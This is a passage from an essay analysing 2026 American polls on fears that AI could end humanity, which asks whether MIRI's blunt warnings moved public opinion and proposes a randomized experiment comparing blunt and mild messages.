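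YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned hardly changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

Several other polls in 2026 covered AI. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 voters for The Argument. Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 adults, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University published its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

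| Sponsor and date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | How big the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
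| Politico, 13–15 September | Whether to pause work on more advanced AI or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | What AI companies should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The wording changes the answers a great deal. Quinnipiac's 73% covers anyone at least somewhat concerned about a potential threat, and Politico's headline figure of 63% includes people who see a moderate risk. Only 17% chose the answer closest to MIRI's view, that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned in 2026 that "a technology" might end the human race, in a question that did not name AI.

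Support for a halt also depends on which options a poll offers. Politico offered a pause or continued development, and nearly half of respondents chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and most people who wanted restraint preferred it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's "stop" option comes closest to MIRI's request, but it applied to American companies rather than the whole world and would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. Independent safety standards had 86% support even if they slowed development, which makes the incrementalists' programme much more popular than MIRI's.

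People may also agree with MIRI and do nothing about it. In the poll that Jain presents, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. A more alarming description of the danger would probably not lead these voters to give AI a higher priority.

Others doubt an earlier step in the argument, that AI will surpass human intelligence, so they have little reason to fear a superintelligence, however plainly MIRI describes it. In late October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

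### Why the trend cannot credit the book

Timing alone doesn't show that MIRI's warnings made people more worried about extinction. Worry was higher in 2026 than at the end of 2024, and the book came out in between, but worry had fallen between 2023 and 2024, when MIRI's public campaign was already under way. YouGov's 2025 comparison can't isolate the book's effect either, because it starts in March, six months before the book came out.

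The split between liberals and conservatives suggests a political cause. Over the same period, Trump championed superintelligence and Sanders proposed to ban it, so people may partly have followed their own side. The book could still have contributed if most of its readers were liberals. The split also varies with the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause.

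By September 2026 there was also much more alarming news, including the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many more people must have seen that news than read the book.

The book's effect would be hard to see in a national poll. The United States has about 260 million adults. If 500,000 of them read the book and all went from unconcerned to concerned, the share of adults who are concerned would rise by 0.2 percentage points. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around 3 points, so it would not detect that change. The book could move the national figure noticeably only by reaching people indirectly, through interviews, journalists and politicians, and its influence would then be very hard to separate from theirs.

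### The comparison that is missing

A test in which the same speaker gives blunt and mild warnings would be most informative if researchers assigned listeners to versions at random and varied the stated danger and the request separately. The speaker could say either that superintelligence will kill everyone or that it poses a serious risk, and could ask for either a worldwide halt or mandatory safety tests, which makes four versions. The version that combines the blunt warning with the request for safety tests resembles ControlAI's statement, and comparing it with MIRI's full message would show whether the claim or the demand puts people off.

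The researchers would need to measure support for a halt and for smaller steps, as well as trust and agreement. They should ask again some weeks later, because people alarmed by a warning may soon stop thinking about it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a halt from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups, or 3,200 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times that many.

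An online sample would not show how legislators respond, and there are too few members of Congress for such an experiment. Local politicians would be a reasonable substitute because they also have to win elections and answer to voters. lgonza's figures imply that Britain has about 17,000 councillors.

A moderate version would be difficult for Soares to record because he would have to say less than he believes. He could do it without lying if he used only claims he accepts, for example that companies are building something they do not understand. The researchers could tell participants afterwards what he had left out.
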